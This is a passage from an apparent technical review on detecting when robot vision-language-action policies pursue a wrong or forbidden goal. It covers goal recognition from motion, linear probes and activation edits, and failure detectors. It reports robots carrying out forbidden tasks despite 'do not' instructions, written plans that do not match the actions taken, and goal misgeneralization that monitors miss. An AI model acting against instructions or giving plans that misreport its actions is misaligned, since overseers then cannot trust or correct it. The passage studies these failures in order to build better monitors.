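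Across three simulators and one real-world setting, Zhou and colleagues report a 28.7% higher success rate and 31.8% shorter execution time than the baselines under severe disturbances. These figures measure the whole system, including the replanning, and do not separate correct alarms from false ones. A robot that halts too often can still reach a good success rate if replanning is quick. The disturbances mainly test whether the robot can recover when something moves or falls, and failing to recover is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal.

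For goal consistency, the origin of the constraints matters more. GPT-4o chooses the subgoal, writes the constraints and then writes the code that checks them. If it interprets "left" as the technician's left when she meant the robot's, the check will pass when the vial is in the wrong bin.

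## Can the goal be inferred from the robot's movements?

A temporal-logic monitor on the bench can report a violation when the gripper opens over the right-hand bin, or at the earliest when it enters the space above that bin. A person watching the arm might guess its destination sooner from the direction of its reach. Goal recognition automates that guess by estimating how probable each goal on a list of candidates is, given the part of the movement seen so far.

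Most methods treat the problem as inverse planning. A planner takes a goal and searches for an efficient way to reach it, measured by distance, time or number of actions. A goal recogniser works from the observed motion back to the goal. For each candidate goal, it computes how efficient the motion would be as a way to reach that goal. If the motion would be a detour on the way to the left bin but not on the way to the right one, it is evidence for the right bin. Bayes' rule then combines this evidence with the prior, the probability each goal had before the arm moved.

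### From cost to probability

The standard formulas come from Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). For each candidate goal *G* and observed actions *O*, a planner finds the cost *c*(*G*, *O*) of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cost *c*(*G*, *Ō*) of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference determines how well the goal predicts the observations:

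$$\Delta(G,O)=c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O),\qquad \frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\bar O\mid G)}=e^{-\beta\,\Delta(G,O)},\qquad P(G\mid O)=\alpha\,P(O\mid G)\,P(G)$$

The constant β is the weight given to inefficiency, so a high β suits an agent that rarely strays from the best route. The constant α makes the two likelihoods add up to 1, so the first equals 1/(1 + *e*^{βΔ}), an S-shaped function of the cost difference Δ.

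The model assumes that an agent prefers more efficient plans. It also assumes that only two plans matter for each goal: the best one that fits the observations and the best one that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner admit that the second assumption is an approximation. If a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one fits the observations, the formula still gives the observations a probability of 50%.

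In the paper's main illustration, an agent walks across an 11 × 11 grid with six possible destinations and takes a slightly roundabout route to destination E. Up to step 3, the recogniser ranks A, B and C highest. After step 7, C and D rank highest, and E stands out only after step 11.

These formulas need two planning problems per goal, and a new observation means solving them all again. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), found two cheaper versions for agents that move through space. Let *s* be the start, *g* a candidate destination and *n* the agent's current position:

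$$\Delta_1=\text{cost}(s\to O\to g)-\text{cost}(s\to g),\qquad \Delta_2=\text{cost}(n\to g)-\text{cost}(s\to g)$$

The first measure is the extra distance that the observed route adds to the shortest trip. It equals Ramírez and Geffner's difference except when every shortest path to a goal passes through the observed points, which never happened in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated tests. The second measure omits the length of the path already travelled. That length is the same for every goal, so omitting it doesn't change the goals' ranking when their prior probabilities are equal.

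The version that takes less computation needs only the current position, so an engineer can compute the values for every position in advance. For the bench, these values would form a map of the workspace that a monitor could check at each step with almost no computation.

### The two-bin calculation

Suppose both bins are 60 cm from the arm's starting point and 60 cm from each other. The technician has asked for the left bin and the robot is usually reliable, so the prior is 95% for the permitted bin and 5% for the forbidden one. The weight β is 0.1 per centimetre. The calculation applies an exponential weight directly to the cheaper cost difference, a form that *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) attributes to later work by Masters and Sardina:

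$$P(g\mid n)\propto P(g)\,e^{-\beta\,[d(n,g)-d(s,g)]}$$

At one point in the reach, the gripper has 32 cm left to the forbidden bin and 44 cm to the permitted one. The cost differences are 32 − 60 = −28 cm and 44 − 60 = −16 cm. The forbidden bin gets a weight of 0.05 × *e*^{2.8}, or 0.82, and the permitted bin 0.95 × *e*^{1.6}, or 4.71. The probability of the forbidden goal is 0.82 / (0.82 + 4.71), which is about 15%.

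| Left to the forbidden bin | Left to the permitted bin | Probability of the forbidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 60 cm | 5% |
| 32 cm | 44 cm | 15% |
| 11 cm | 52 cm | 76% |
| 0 cm | 60 cm | 96% |

The gripper is almost halfway through its journey when the probability reaches 15%. The probability passes 50% only when the gripper is 29 cm closer to the forbidden bin than to the permitted one. At 76%, the gripper has 11 cm left to travel, and the arm needs some of that distance to stop. A monitor that waited for 95% would raise the alarm when the gripper was almost at the bin.

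These probabilities depend heavily on the priors and on β. With equal priors, the same two positions would give 77% and 98%. Equal priors may be more accurate for some robots, since π0.5 often did the familiar task instead of the requested one in Fang and colleagues' trials. Doubling β instead would give 37% and more than 99%, but the monitor would also react more strongly when an arm on its way to the left bin swings right to avoid a beaker.

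The exact formula matters too. Putting the difference that takes less computation into Ramírez and Geffner's S-shaped function, with the same priors and β, would give about 6% and 7%. The distance already travelled cancels out between the goals in the exponential form but not in the S-shaped form, where leaving it out pushes both likelihoods so close to 1 that they hardly differ. Masters and Sardina proved that this change preserves the order of the goals when the priors are equal, but not that it preserves the probabilities, which a monitor with an alarm threshold depends on.

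### Goals that share a path

No recogniser can distinguish two goals from movement alone while the movements towards them are the same. If the arm always lifts the vial 20 cm straight up before moving sideways, the lift is equally consistent with either bin, and better cameras won't help. The near-identical action chunks that Jang and colleagues found partway through a task are a version of the same problem. During a shared stretch, evidence about the goal has to come from another source, such as the network's internal state.

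Ramírez and Geffner measured how long such ambiguity lasts in a puzzle where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With 10% of the actions observed, the true word always had the top rank, but an average of six words shared it. That average fell to 2.2 words with 50% of the actions observed and to 1.3 with 70%.

Worst-case distinctiveness puts a number on the problem. It is the greatest distance, or number of steps, that an agent can cover on an efficient route to one goal while remaining on an efficient route to another:

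$$\text{wcd}=\max_{g\neq g'}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*(g),\;\pi'\in\Pi^*(g')}\big|\,\text{shared beginning of }\pi\text{ and }\pi'\,\big|$$

Here Π\*(*g*) is the set of optimal routes to *g*. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas developed goal recognition design, which changes the environment to make this number smaller. On the bench, an engineer could remove the shared lift or add a divider that makes the two routes diverge from the start.

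Moving the bins would help even more. Suppose they stand on opposite sides of the starting point, each still 60 cm from it. After moving 30 cm towards the forbidden bin, the arm is 30 cm from that bin and 90 cm from the permitted one. With the same prior and weight, the probability is already 96%, which the original layout reached only on arrival. For a fixed workstation, this is probably the easiest improvement, and it requires no change to the robot's policy.

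The robot can also move in a way that reveals its goal early. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, define legible planning as creating plans whose goal an observer can best distinguish from other candidates. A legible reach for the left bin would swing wide to the left from the start, even though the straight line is shorter. This movement takes longer, and the policy must be able to produce it. A VLA that learns by imitation would presumably need demonstrations in which people moved legibly towards each bin.

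### Tests in continuous space

Published accuracy in continuous space is modest, and most tests use simulated mobile robots rather than robot arms. In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) simulated navigation through a 3D office environment with ten candidate destinations. Their method divides the cost of the ideal route to each goal by the cost of a route that passes through the observed points, and ranks goals higher the closer this ratio is to 1. The basic version ranked the true goal first 20% of the time and the best version 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. When they added nine destinations close to existing ones, the figures were 20% and 26%.

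The improvement to 40% came from permanently discarding a goal once the agent turned sharply away from it. Vered and Kaminka call this risky, because the recogniser can never return to a goal it has wrongly discarded. The risk is worse for a monitor, which would rule out the forbidden bin as a goal if the arm turned away to avoid an obstacle before heading for that bin.

Even an imperfect recogniser can be useful to a teammate. In a simulated football field, one robot had to take up a position that depended on where the other was going. Over 193 runs, for every combination of starting point and destination, it arrived sooner on average when it used goal recognition than when it waited for the other robot to arrive. It was always slower than a robot that knew the destination in advance. A football robot that guesses wrong can correct its course, but a monitor that raises its alarm after the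 vial has fallen is too late to prevent the fall.

Slow computation used to be another obstacle. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi, 2023) compared methods on a simulated wheeled robot in a 10 m × 10 m area with walls. Earlier methods, including Vered and Kaminka's, called a motion planner repeatedly during the movement and needed more than an hour of computation per problem. Tesch and colleagues instead compute several likely trajectories to each goal in advance. During the movement, they only measure how far the robot is from where it would be on each trajectory at that moment, which takes less than 0.1 seconds.

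With seven candidate goals and six observations spread evenly along the path, the method identified the right goal in 42% to 50% of cases, compared with 41% and 44% for the earlier methods. The reported "accuracy" is 85% to 87%, but this appears to give credit for each wrong goal the method correctly rejected. A recogniser that names one of seven goals and is wrong half the time would score about 86% on this measure.

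### Learning how the robot really moves

All of these methods assume that the agent is roughly efficient, yet a robot arm may have habits that no planner would predict. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, replace the planner with imitation learning. They collect demonstrations for each candidate goal, including clumsy ones, and train one small policy per goal to reproduce them. To recognise a goal, they feed the observed states to every policy and compare the actions each one would have taken with the actions the agent did take. The goal with the smallest average squared error wins:

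$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\pi_g(s_t)-a_t\big\|^2$$

The motivating example is a person who walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, though a route that starts eastwards is equally short. If this person heads east, a recogniser that assumes only efficiency can't tell whether they are going to the store or to work, but one that has learned their habit infers that they are going to work. In a grid-world version with two goals, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after 20% to 40% of the path. GRAQL, a recogniser that learns efficient behaviour from rewards, had F1 scores of about 0.3 to 0.5. F1 combines false and missed identifications into one number, where 1 is perfect.

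Elhadad and colleagues also varied how much of the path they gave the recogniser. The table gives F1 scores for six candidate goals in the grid world, first for an agent that takes the shortest path and then for one that makes needless turns before each step. One of the two GRAIL versions copies actions directly, while the other trains against a network that learns to distinguish copies from demonstrations.

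| Recogniser | Efficient agent: 10%, 20%, 30% of path seen | Agent with needless turns: 10%, 20%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | 0.51, 0.81, 0.87 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.57 |
| GRAIL, direct copying | 0.37, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.42, 0.63, 0.84 |
| GRAIL, adversarial | 0.58, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.47, 0.71, 0.79 |

The needless turns made GRAQL perform much worse at every stage but affected GRAIL much less. The test was small, with three paths per goal, and the scores for direct copying varied widely between runs.

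The result closest to the bench comes from a simulated arm that had to reach one of four points in space. Given only the first 2% of the movement, GRAIL with direct copying outperformed a reward-trained recogniser at every noise level, by up to about 0.4 in F1. Recognition came earlier than the two-bin calculation would suggest because the tasks differ. An arm that reaches straight for one of a few fixed points shows its direction in its first commands, and the recogniser had learned those commands from 150 demonstrations per goal. The test also used no prior in favour of one goal. If the arm first had to pick up a vial, much of its path would be the same for either bin.

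A GRAIL monitor would also need demonstrations of the forbidden outcome. In the vial example, someone could record the arm putting empty vials in the right bin. Recording a robot pouring solvent onto a heater would be dangerous, so that demonstration would have to be simulated.

### Is there a goal to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They start from a definition close to the one behind inverse planning, in which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. They imagine a mouse that may or may not want cheese, placed in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese.

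The more serious problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise is granularity, meaning that the same behavior fits both specific and general goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. They conclude that measuring goals from behavior shows how well a model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

The bench has the same ambiguity as CoinRun. An arm moving toward the right bin could be pursuing "the right bin", "the bin with the label" or "the place where the demonstrations ended". A monitor only has to distinguish between the listed outcomes, so it doesn't have to choose between these descriptions. Under all of them, the vial ends up in the right bin, which the specification forbids.

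That task has an objective test. An engineer can let the arm finish many rollouts with empty vials and look at those where the monitor's probability was about 76%. If the vial landed in the right bin in about 76% of them, the monitor is well calibrated for those conditions, whatever one thinks about the goals of machines. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to practical uses like this, provided that people state the modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their objection still applies when someone wants to know what the robot will do after the bins change places. The three descriptions then lead to different predictions, and the earlier rollouts may not show which is right.

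### When the true goal is not on the list

Restricting the monitor to listed outcomes answers the philosophical objection but creates a practical problem, because the robot's actual goal may not be on the list. The standard definition of goal recognition, as given in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), assumes that exactly one of the candidates is correct. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) likewise gives the robot a finite list of goals a person might have, and assumes the person does not switch goals partway through. Elhadad and colleagues name the closed list as a limitation of GRAIL and leave unknown goals to future work.

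The probabilities add up to 1 over the list, so a recogniser can give one candidate a high probability even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose the arm is carrying the vial to a sink that isn't on the list. It has travelled 70 cm and is now 40 cm from the permitted bin and 50 cm from the forbidden one. The two-bin formula gives the permitted bin a probability of 98%, even though a trip there by this route would be 110 cm long instead of 60 cm. The permitted bin explains the arm's movement poorly, and its probability is high only because the forbidden bin is a worse explanation and started with a low prior.

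Δ₂, the cost difference that takes less computation, hides this because it leaves out the distance already travelled. Masters and Sardina's first version, Δ₁, includes that distance and gives extra distances of 50 cm for the permitted bin and 60 cm for the forbidden one. A monitor can therefore compute both, using Δ₂ to compare the goals and Δ₁ to check whether any of them fits. An engineer could use the longest detours in acceptable rollouts to set a limit on the extra distance, and have the monitor report "no listed goal fits" when every goal exceeds it. That report would not show whether the robot was pursuing an unlisted goal or wandering aimlessly, but either would be a reason to inspect the robot.

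The check fails when the unlisted goal lies along the permitted route. For example, an arm that sets the vial down on the bench just short of the left bin makes no detour, so its movement fits the permitted goal until the gripper opens. Only a check on the outcome, such as **G**(*done* → *left*), will catch the error.

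## Can the goal be read from the robot's stated plan or internal state?

While the arm lifts the vial straight up, its movement doesn't show which bin it will go to, but a written plan or the VLA's internal values might. Some VLAs write out a plan before they move, and every VLA computes its movements from internal values that an engineer can record. Both are available before the routes to the bins separate, but they help a monitor only if they reliably predict what the arm does next.

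### Robots that write a plan first

A reasoning VLA generates text before movement. The idea comes from chain-of-thought, in which language models solve hard problems more reliably by first writing out intermediate steps. The robot version is called embodied chain-of-thought.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a model from π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split LIBERO demonstrations into steps and describe each step in a sentence, and checked the results by hand. They then trained π0 to produce both the sentences and the movements. Two special tokens switch the model between writing and moving. Each piece of text lists the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step.

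The model may correctly write that the next object to pick up is the alphabet soup, but the gripper may then take the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. It is a form of the reasoning-action misalignment that Sinha and colleagues describe.

On the ten tasks in the smallest training set, the text plans were always correct, and most failures came from actions that did not carry them out. The plan is therefore a useful reference for a monitor, at least on familiar tasks.

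### Choosing the actions that match the plan

Wu and colleagues' method, SEAL, checks the actions against the plan before the robot executes them. After writing each new piece of text, the policy generates ten candidate action sequences, each lasting until it would write again. It generates them in ten parallel copies of the simulator, because it needs to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. GPT-4o then receives the planned step, an image of the starting scene and images of the final state, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

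The table compares success rates for the same reasoning VLA with and without SEAL. The new combinations are tasks such as "put A and C in the basket" for a robot that learned A and B together and C separately.

| Training data | Familiar tasks, without and with SEAL | New combinations, without and with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 92%, 96% | 18%, 16% |
| 10 tasks plus extra basket tasks | 86%, 94% | 23%, 26% |
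| Full LIBERO-100 set | 89%, 97% | 38%, 53% |

SEAL raised success rates by up to 8 percentage points on familiar tasks and up to 15 on new combinations. It did not help with new combinations when training covered only ten tasks, because it can only choose among the sequences the policy proposes. Even with the largest training set, success at putting the milk and the tomato sauce in the basket rose only from 2% to 4%.

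These results also depend on perfect predictions. The experiments ran in simulation, and the predictions came from copies of the same simulator. Once a sequence passed, the researchers set every copy to that sequence's final state, so the predicted outcome always came true. A physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital twin, and neither would be exact. Each GPT-4o query also took 7 to 10 seconds, although running the queries in the background kept the average delay to 347 ms per step. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, which is a serious weakness for a monitor that must detect whether the arm is holding a vial.

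A robot can follow its stated plan and still do the wrong task. SEAL compares the outcome with the robot's own text, not with the technician's instruction. If the VLA wrote "place the vial in the right bin", SEAL would pick the candidate that did that, making the robot better at the forbidden task. A goal monitor therefore also needs to check the plan against the specification. This check is comparatively easy because it can happen before the arm moves, but it is of little use if the arm does not follow the plan.

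### Does the text drive the movement?

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that a written plan needs to serve as a safety check. Correctability means that a monitor can detect and improve faulty reasoning while the model is still writing. Actionability means that the improved reasoning changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction.

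The TRUST monitor is a separate network that receives the robot's camera images and the unfinished text, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST steers the model towards words that are more likely to lead to a correct text. It agreed with an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, on 88.9% of texts from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, and on 85.4% of texts from DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The choice of judge matters, though, as TRUST caught 86.4% of the incorrect texts in the main test but 71.2% on 100 driving scenes that GPT-5.6 Sol judged instead.

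Both models could be corrected. In DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. But task success over 1,509 simulated episodes barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

The gripper's movements suggest why. About 81% of DeepThinkVLA's texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the action chunk that followed, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in 76.1%. The last figure is hard to interpret because a robot might write "grasp the bowl" well before reaching it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%.

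Karnik and colleagues also replaced the robot's text in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. It also succeeded in 91% when they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant, and the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Still, a monitor that inferred this robot's goal from its text would often be wrong.

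By contrast, the driving model's share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0% with TRUST, and its collision rate in 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the model's text referred to a green light meant for traffic going straight, and the car continued into a left turn. When the researchers substituted text that identified the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed to a stop.

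The plan's text also affects performance in at least one robot-arm model. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), deleting a small VLA's plan lowered its success rate from 100% to 60%, and substituting a plan for a different task lowered it to 55%. The robot still completed the original task in more than half of the episodes with the substituted plan, and a monitor that relied on that plan would have reported the wrong goal in all of those.

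Agreement between a robot's text and its movement doesn't prove that one caused the other. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy actually chooses its action. They show that a faithful policy always produces text consistent with its observations and actions, but that an unfaithful policy can produce consistent text too. To test for faithfulness, a researcher therefore has to intervene. For example, if a car's text cites a fallen tree as the reason for a lane change, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is edited out of the image.

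An explanation produced in this way could still be useful for monitoring if it reliably predicted the movement. But a familiar scene may prompt both the usual text and the usual movement, so that they agree until the scene becomes unfamiliar. In a bench test with empty vials, an engineer can write "right bin" into the plan and watch where the arm goes to check whether its movement follows the text.

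### Probes and edits

Instead of reading the text, a monitor can look inside the network. A VLA such as OpenVLA splits its instruction and images into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at each layer. OpenVLA has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. For an activation *h* and a list of possible goals, it learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each goal, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

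$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the goal, but not that the network uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activation while the network runs. They either replace it with the activation from a run with a different instruction (activation patching) or add a fixed vector computed from earlier runs (steering). If the robot switches tasks, the edited activation helped determine the goal.

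Most probes of VLAs recover a quantity's current value. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding test of whether the activation and a candidate action sequence together predict the quantity's future value. For the bench, this would mean predicting whether the vial will be over the right bin after the next action chunk. Failure detectors such as SAFE also use a VLA's activations, but they predict failure rather than the goal.

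### "Do not" had no detectable effect

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) ran the most direct test of goal monitoring so far, in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*. They used OpenVLA in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen scene. At every step, the simulator checked whether the robot had reached any of the ten goals, so they knew which task it had carried out regardless of its instruction. If it reached none, they recorded a stall. They defined each specification as a set of allowed outcomes. "Put the bowl on the stove" allows only that task, while "do not put the bowl on the stove" allows the other nine tasks or doing nothing.

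Given ordinary instructions, OpenVLA completed the requested task in 78% of 352 rollouts. When told not to do a task, it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts (79%) and stalled in the other 25. Srivastava and Aqlan also matched 92 cases by task and starting state. In these, OpenVLA carried out the task 81 times when told to do it and 76 times when told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

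None of the five phrasings tested offered much protection. OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 27 of 30 rollouts with "do not" and in 13 of 20 with "never", the word in the technician's instruction. No instruction in its LIBERO-Goal training data contained a negation.

The network did encode the word "not". A linear classifier could tell it from neutral words of the same length with perfect accuracy at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28 (chance is 50%). But the word hardly changed the probe's estimate of the goal. On images from a given task, the probe gave that task a probability of at least 73% through layer 28, whether the instruction was to do the task, not to do it, or to do it with "please" added. When the instruction was for another task, the probability fell to 5% or less.

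π0.5 has the same problem as OpenVLA. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate", and it succeeded on 2.60% of them in simulation. They then added small layers that shift the internal representation of such an instruction towards that of one that names an allowed item, such as "place the hamburger on the plate". Success rose to 88.45% in simulation, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real robot. The layers are trained for a given set of prohibitions, so it is unclear how far the improvement would extend to new ones.

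Srivastava and Aqlan forbade whole tasks and did not test restrictions on how to do a task, such as "don't carry the vial over the heater". These restrictions may be no safer, since *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that current VLAs do not reliably follow instructions about how to act.

### Where the goal is, and what editing it does

Srivastava and Aqlan next located the goal inside OpenVLA. They took an image from one task and replaced some activations with those produced by another task's instruction. They then measured how far the first action moved towards the other task's action, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch).

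At layer 8, patching the words of the instruction gave 0.94, while patching the last token of the prompt, from which the network produces its first action value, gave 0.04. From layer 16 onwards, patching the words gave 0.18 and patching the last token gave 0.77. Information about the goal therefore moves from the instruction to the last token between layers 12 and 16.

Changing the last token after layer 16 did not correct a wrong goal when the robot ran a whole task, although the result above seems to suggest it as an easy fix.

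| Edit | Layer | Rollouts in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors added to the instruction's words | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors added at later layers | 12 to 20 | 0 of 122 |
| Activations replaced once, before the action begins | 16 | 0 of 36 |
| Activations replaced at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Activations replaced at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

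OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of tokens, one for each dimension of the action. Changing the last prompt token transferred 95% of the first dimension but no more than 4% of any other, probably because the later action tokens still drew on the original instruction. An edit therefore has to come early, before the goal spreads, or cover every action token. Covering every token requires running the network under the desired instruction at every step, so it is more useful for research than for correcting a robot. The sample is also small, and with 0 successes in 18 rollouts, the true success rate could be as high as 18%.

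### A monitor that reads the goal

To turn the probe into a monitor, Srivastava and Aqlan compare the most probable goal outside the allowed set *A* with the most probable goal inside it:

$$s_t=\max_{k\notin A}\log p(k\mid h_t)-\max_{k\in A}\log p(k\mid h_t)$$

If a probe on the bench assigned a probability of 60% to the right bin and 30% to the left bin, the score would be log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. The monitor raises an alarm only if the score stays above a threshold for ten consecutive steps. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at most 10% of acceptable rollouts with ordinary instructions trigger an alarm.

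When the instruction prohibited a task, this monitor flagged all 95 forbidden executions, but it also flagged all 25 stalls, in which the policy had complied. The probe's output follows the task named in the instruction, so the monitor did no better than a rule that raises an alarm at the word "not". A failure detector based on entropy, a measure of how undecided the policy is between actions, flagged only 21% of the forbidden executions. OpenVLA's entropy was generally no higher during these executions.

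The more informative test changed the instruction partway through a rollout. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 rollouts, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. The next table gives the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random violating rollout higher than a random compliant one, where 0.5 is chance. The first column compares only rollouts with the same pair of old and new tasks. The last column shows how many ignored instructions triggered an alarm.

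| Monitor | AUROC, same task pair | AUROC, wrong task completed (17 rollouts) | Ignored instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Probe on camera image and instruction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 85% |
| Guess from task pair and time of change | 0.76 | – | – |
| Probe for success, layer 32 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.59 | 0.67 | 39% |

Comparing results within task pairs is necessary because OpenVLA always switched for some pairs and never for others. Across all pairs, a guess based only on the pair and the time of the change scored 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the goal probe. Within pairs, the goal probe clearly outperformed both failure detectors, but its lead over the guess could be due to chance. The probe raised false alarms in 13% of the rollouts in which OpenVLA followed the new instruction.

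Most of the violations were stalls. The 17 rollouts in which the robot completed a wrong task are the closest match to an arm delivering the vial to the wrong bin. The goal probe did best on them, but 17 is a small sample. All of these results come from one VLA in one simulated kitchen.

The probe in the table's second row combines features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, with a list of the words in the instruction, and has no access to OpenVLA's internals. It performed about as well as the internal probe, so an engineer could build a similar monitor for a robot whose manufacturer does not reveal the network.

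The probe's training data may explain its behaviour under prohibitions. All 79 failures under ordinary instructions were stalls, so whenever OpenVLA completed a task in those rollouts, it was the one named in the instruction. A probe trained on them cannot learn to distinguish the named task from the executed one. To read out the pursued goal, a probe would also need training rollouts in which the robot competently did something other than the named task.

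### The coin that left no trace

A probe can also work only if the network represents the relevant fact. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned to CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin at the far right runs past a coin placed elsewhere. They let the agent request help at any step. When it did, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the action for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal request rates.

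Five of the methods requested help when the agent's action probabilities indicated uncertainty. All five did better than never requesting help, but worse than requesting it at random. The agent mostly requested help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin. It was confident while making the mistake, much like OpenVLA when carrying out a forbidden task.

Two other methods used an anomaly detector, which learns what is normal during training and measures how far each new observation is from that. The one using the agent's internal features did about as well as random requests, and its requests showed no connection to the coin. The one using the raw image barely outperformed the uncertainty methods, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

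To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking programs directly in the test levels, which would not be possible in practice. The program given the raw image requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The program given the agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably don't represent the coin at all. A probe trained to find the coin from the features would test this more directly.

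The gap arose because the agent could earn its reward in training without detecting the coin. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within just the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. Such an agent presumably has to represent the coin, and a monitor could use that representation.

### What a probe can and cannot find

A probe can detect only what the network represents, which may include a goal. If the CoinRun agent's features are the same with and without a coin, a monitor built only on those features cannot detect that the agent is passing a coin.

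A network can also encode a difference that doesn't affect what the robot does. One example is the word "not". Another is the object names that Jiang and colleagues swapped, which the policies encoded but rarely acted on. A monitor that treated the encoded name as the robot's goal would have reported no problem while the gripper closed on the wrong object.

Suppose only capped vials on the bench may go in the left bin, but the demonstrations put every vial there. The policy could learn this task without distinguishing capped from uncapped vials, so its activations may not show whether a vial has a cap. An engineer can check by training a probe on the policy's activations for images of both kinds of vial. If the probe fails, the monitor needs its own camera check for caps. If the probe succeeds, the engineer still has to test whether the arm treats the two kinds differently.

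## How well do learned failure detectors catch a wrong goal?

Most monitors for VLAs are failure detectors, which estimate whether the robot is failing at its task. Srivastava and Aqlan's probe instead tries to identify the goal. At each step, a failure detector computes a score from the robot's actions, internal features or camera images, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An arm that delivers the vial to the wrong bin has failed at its task, so an ideal failure detector would catch it. Whether a real detector catches it depends on which signal it computes the score from, because the arm still moves smoothly, repeats something it has practised and finishes on time.

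Researchers use four main signals to detect failure. Three come from the policy: disagreement between successive action chunks, distance from familiar data, and patterns in the internal features that a classifier has learned to associate with failure. The fourth comes from a separate vision-language model (VLM), which judges the robot's progress from video.

### Disagreement between action chunks

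A policy that outputs action chunks usually replaces each chunk before finishing it. For example, it might predict 16 actions, execute eight, and then predict 16 more. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same time steps. If they differ sharply, the policy has changed its plan, and a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably failing.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this idea into STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), which is one half of their runtime monitor, Sentinel. They tested it on diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, so the same image can lead to different plans. An arm may pass a beaker on either side, for example, and two single samples could disagree only because one goes left and the other goes right.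 STAC therefore draws a whole batch of chunks at each prediction and compares the old and new batches as probability distributions. It adds up the distances over the rollout:

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),\qquad t=jk$$

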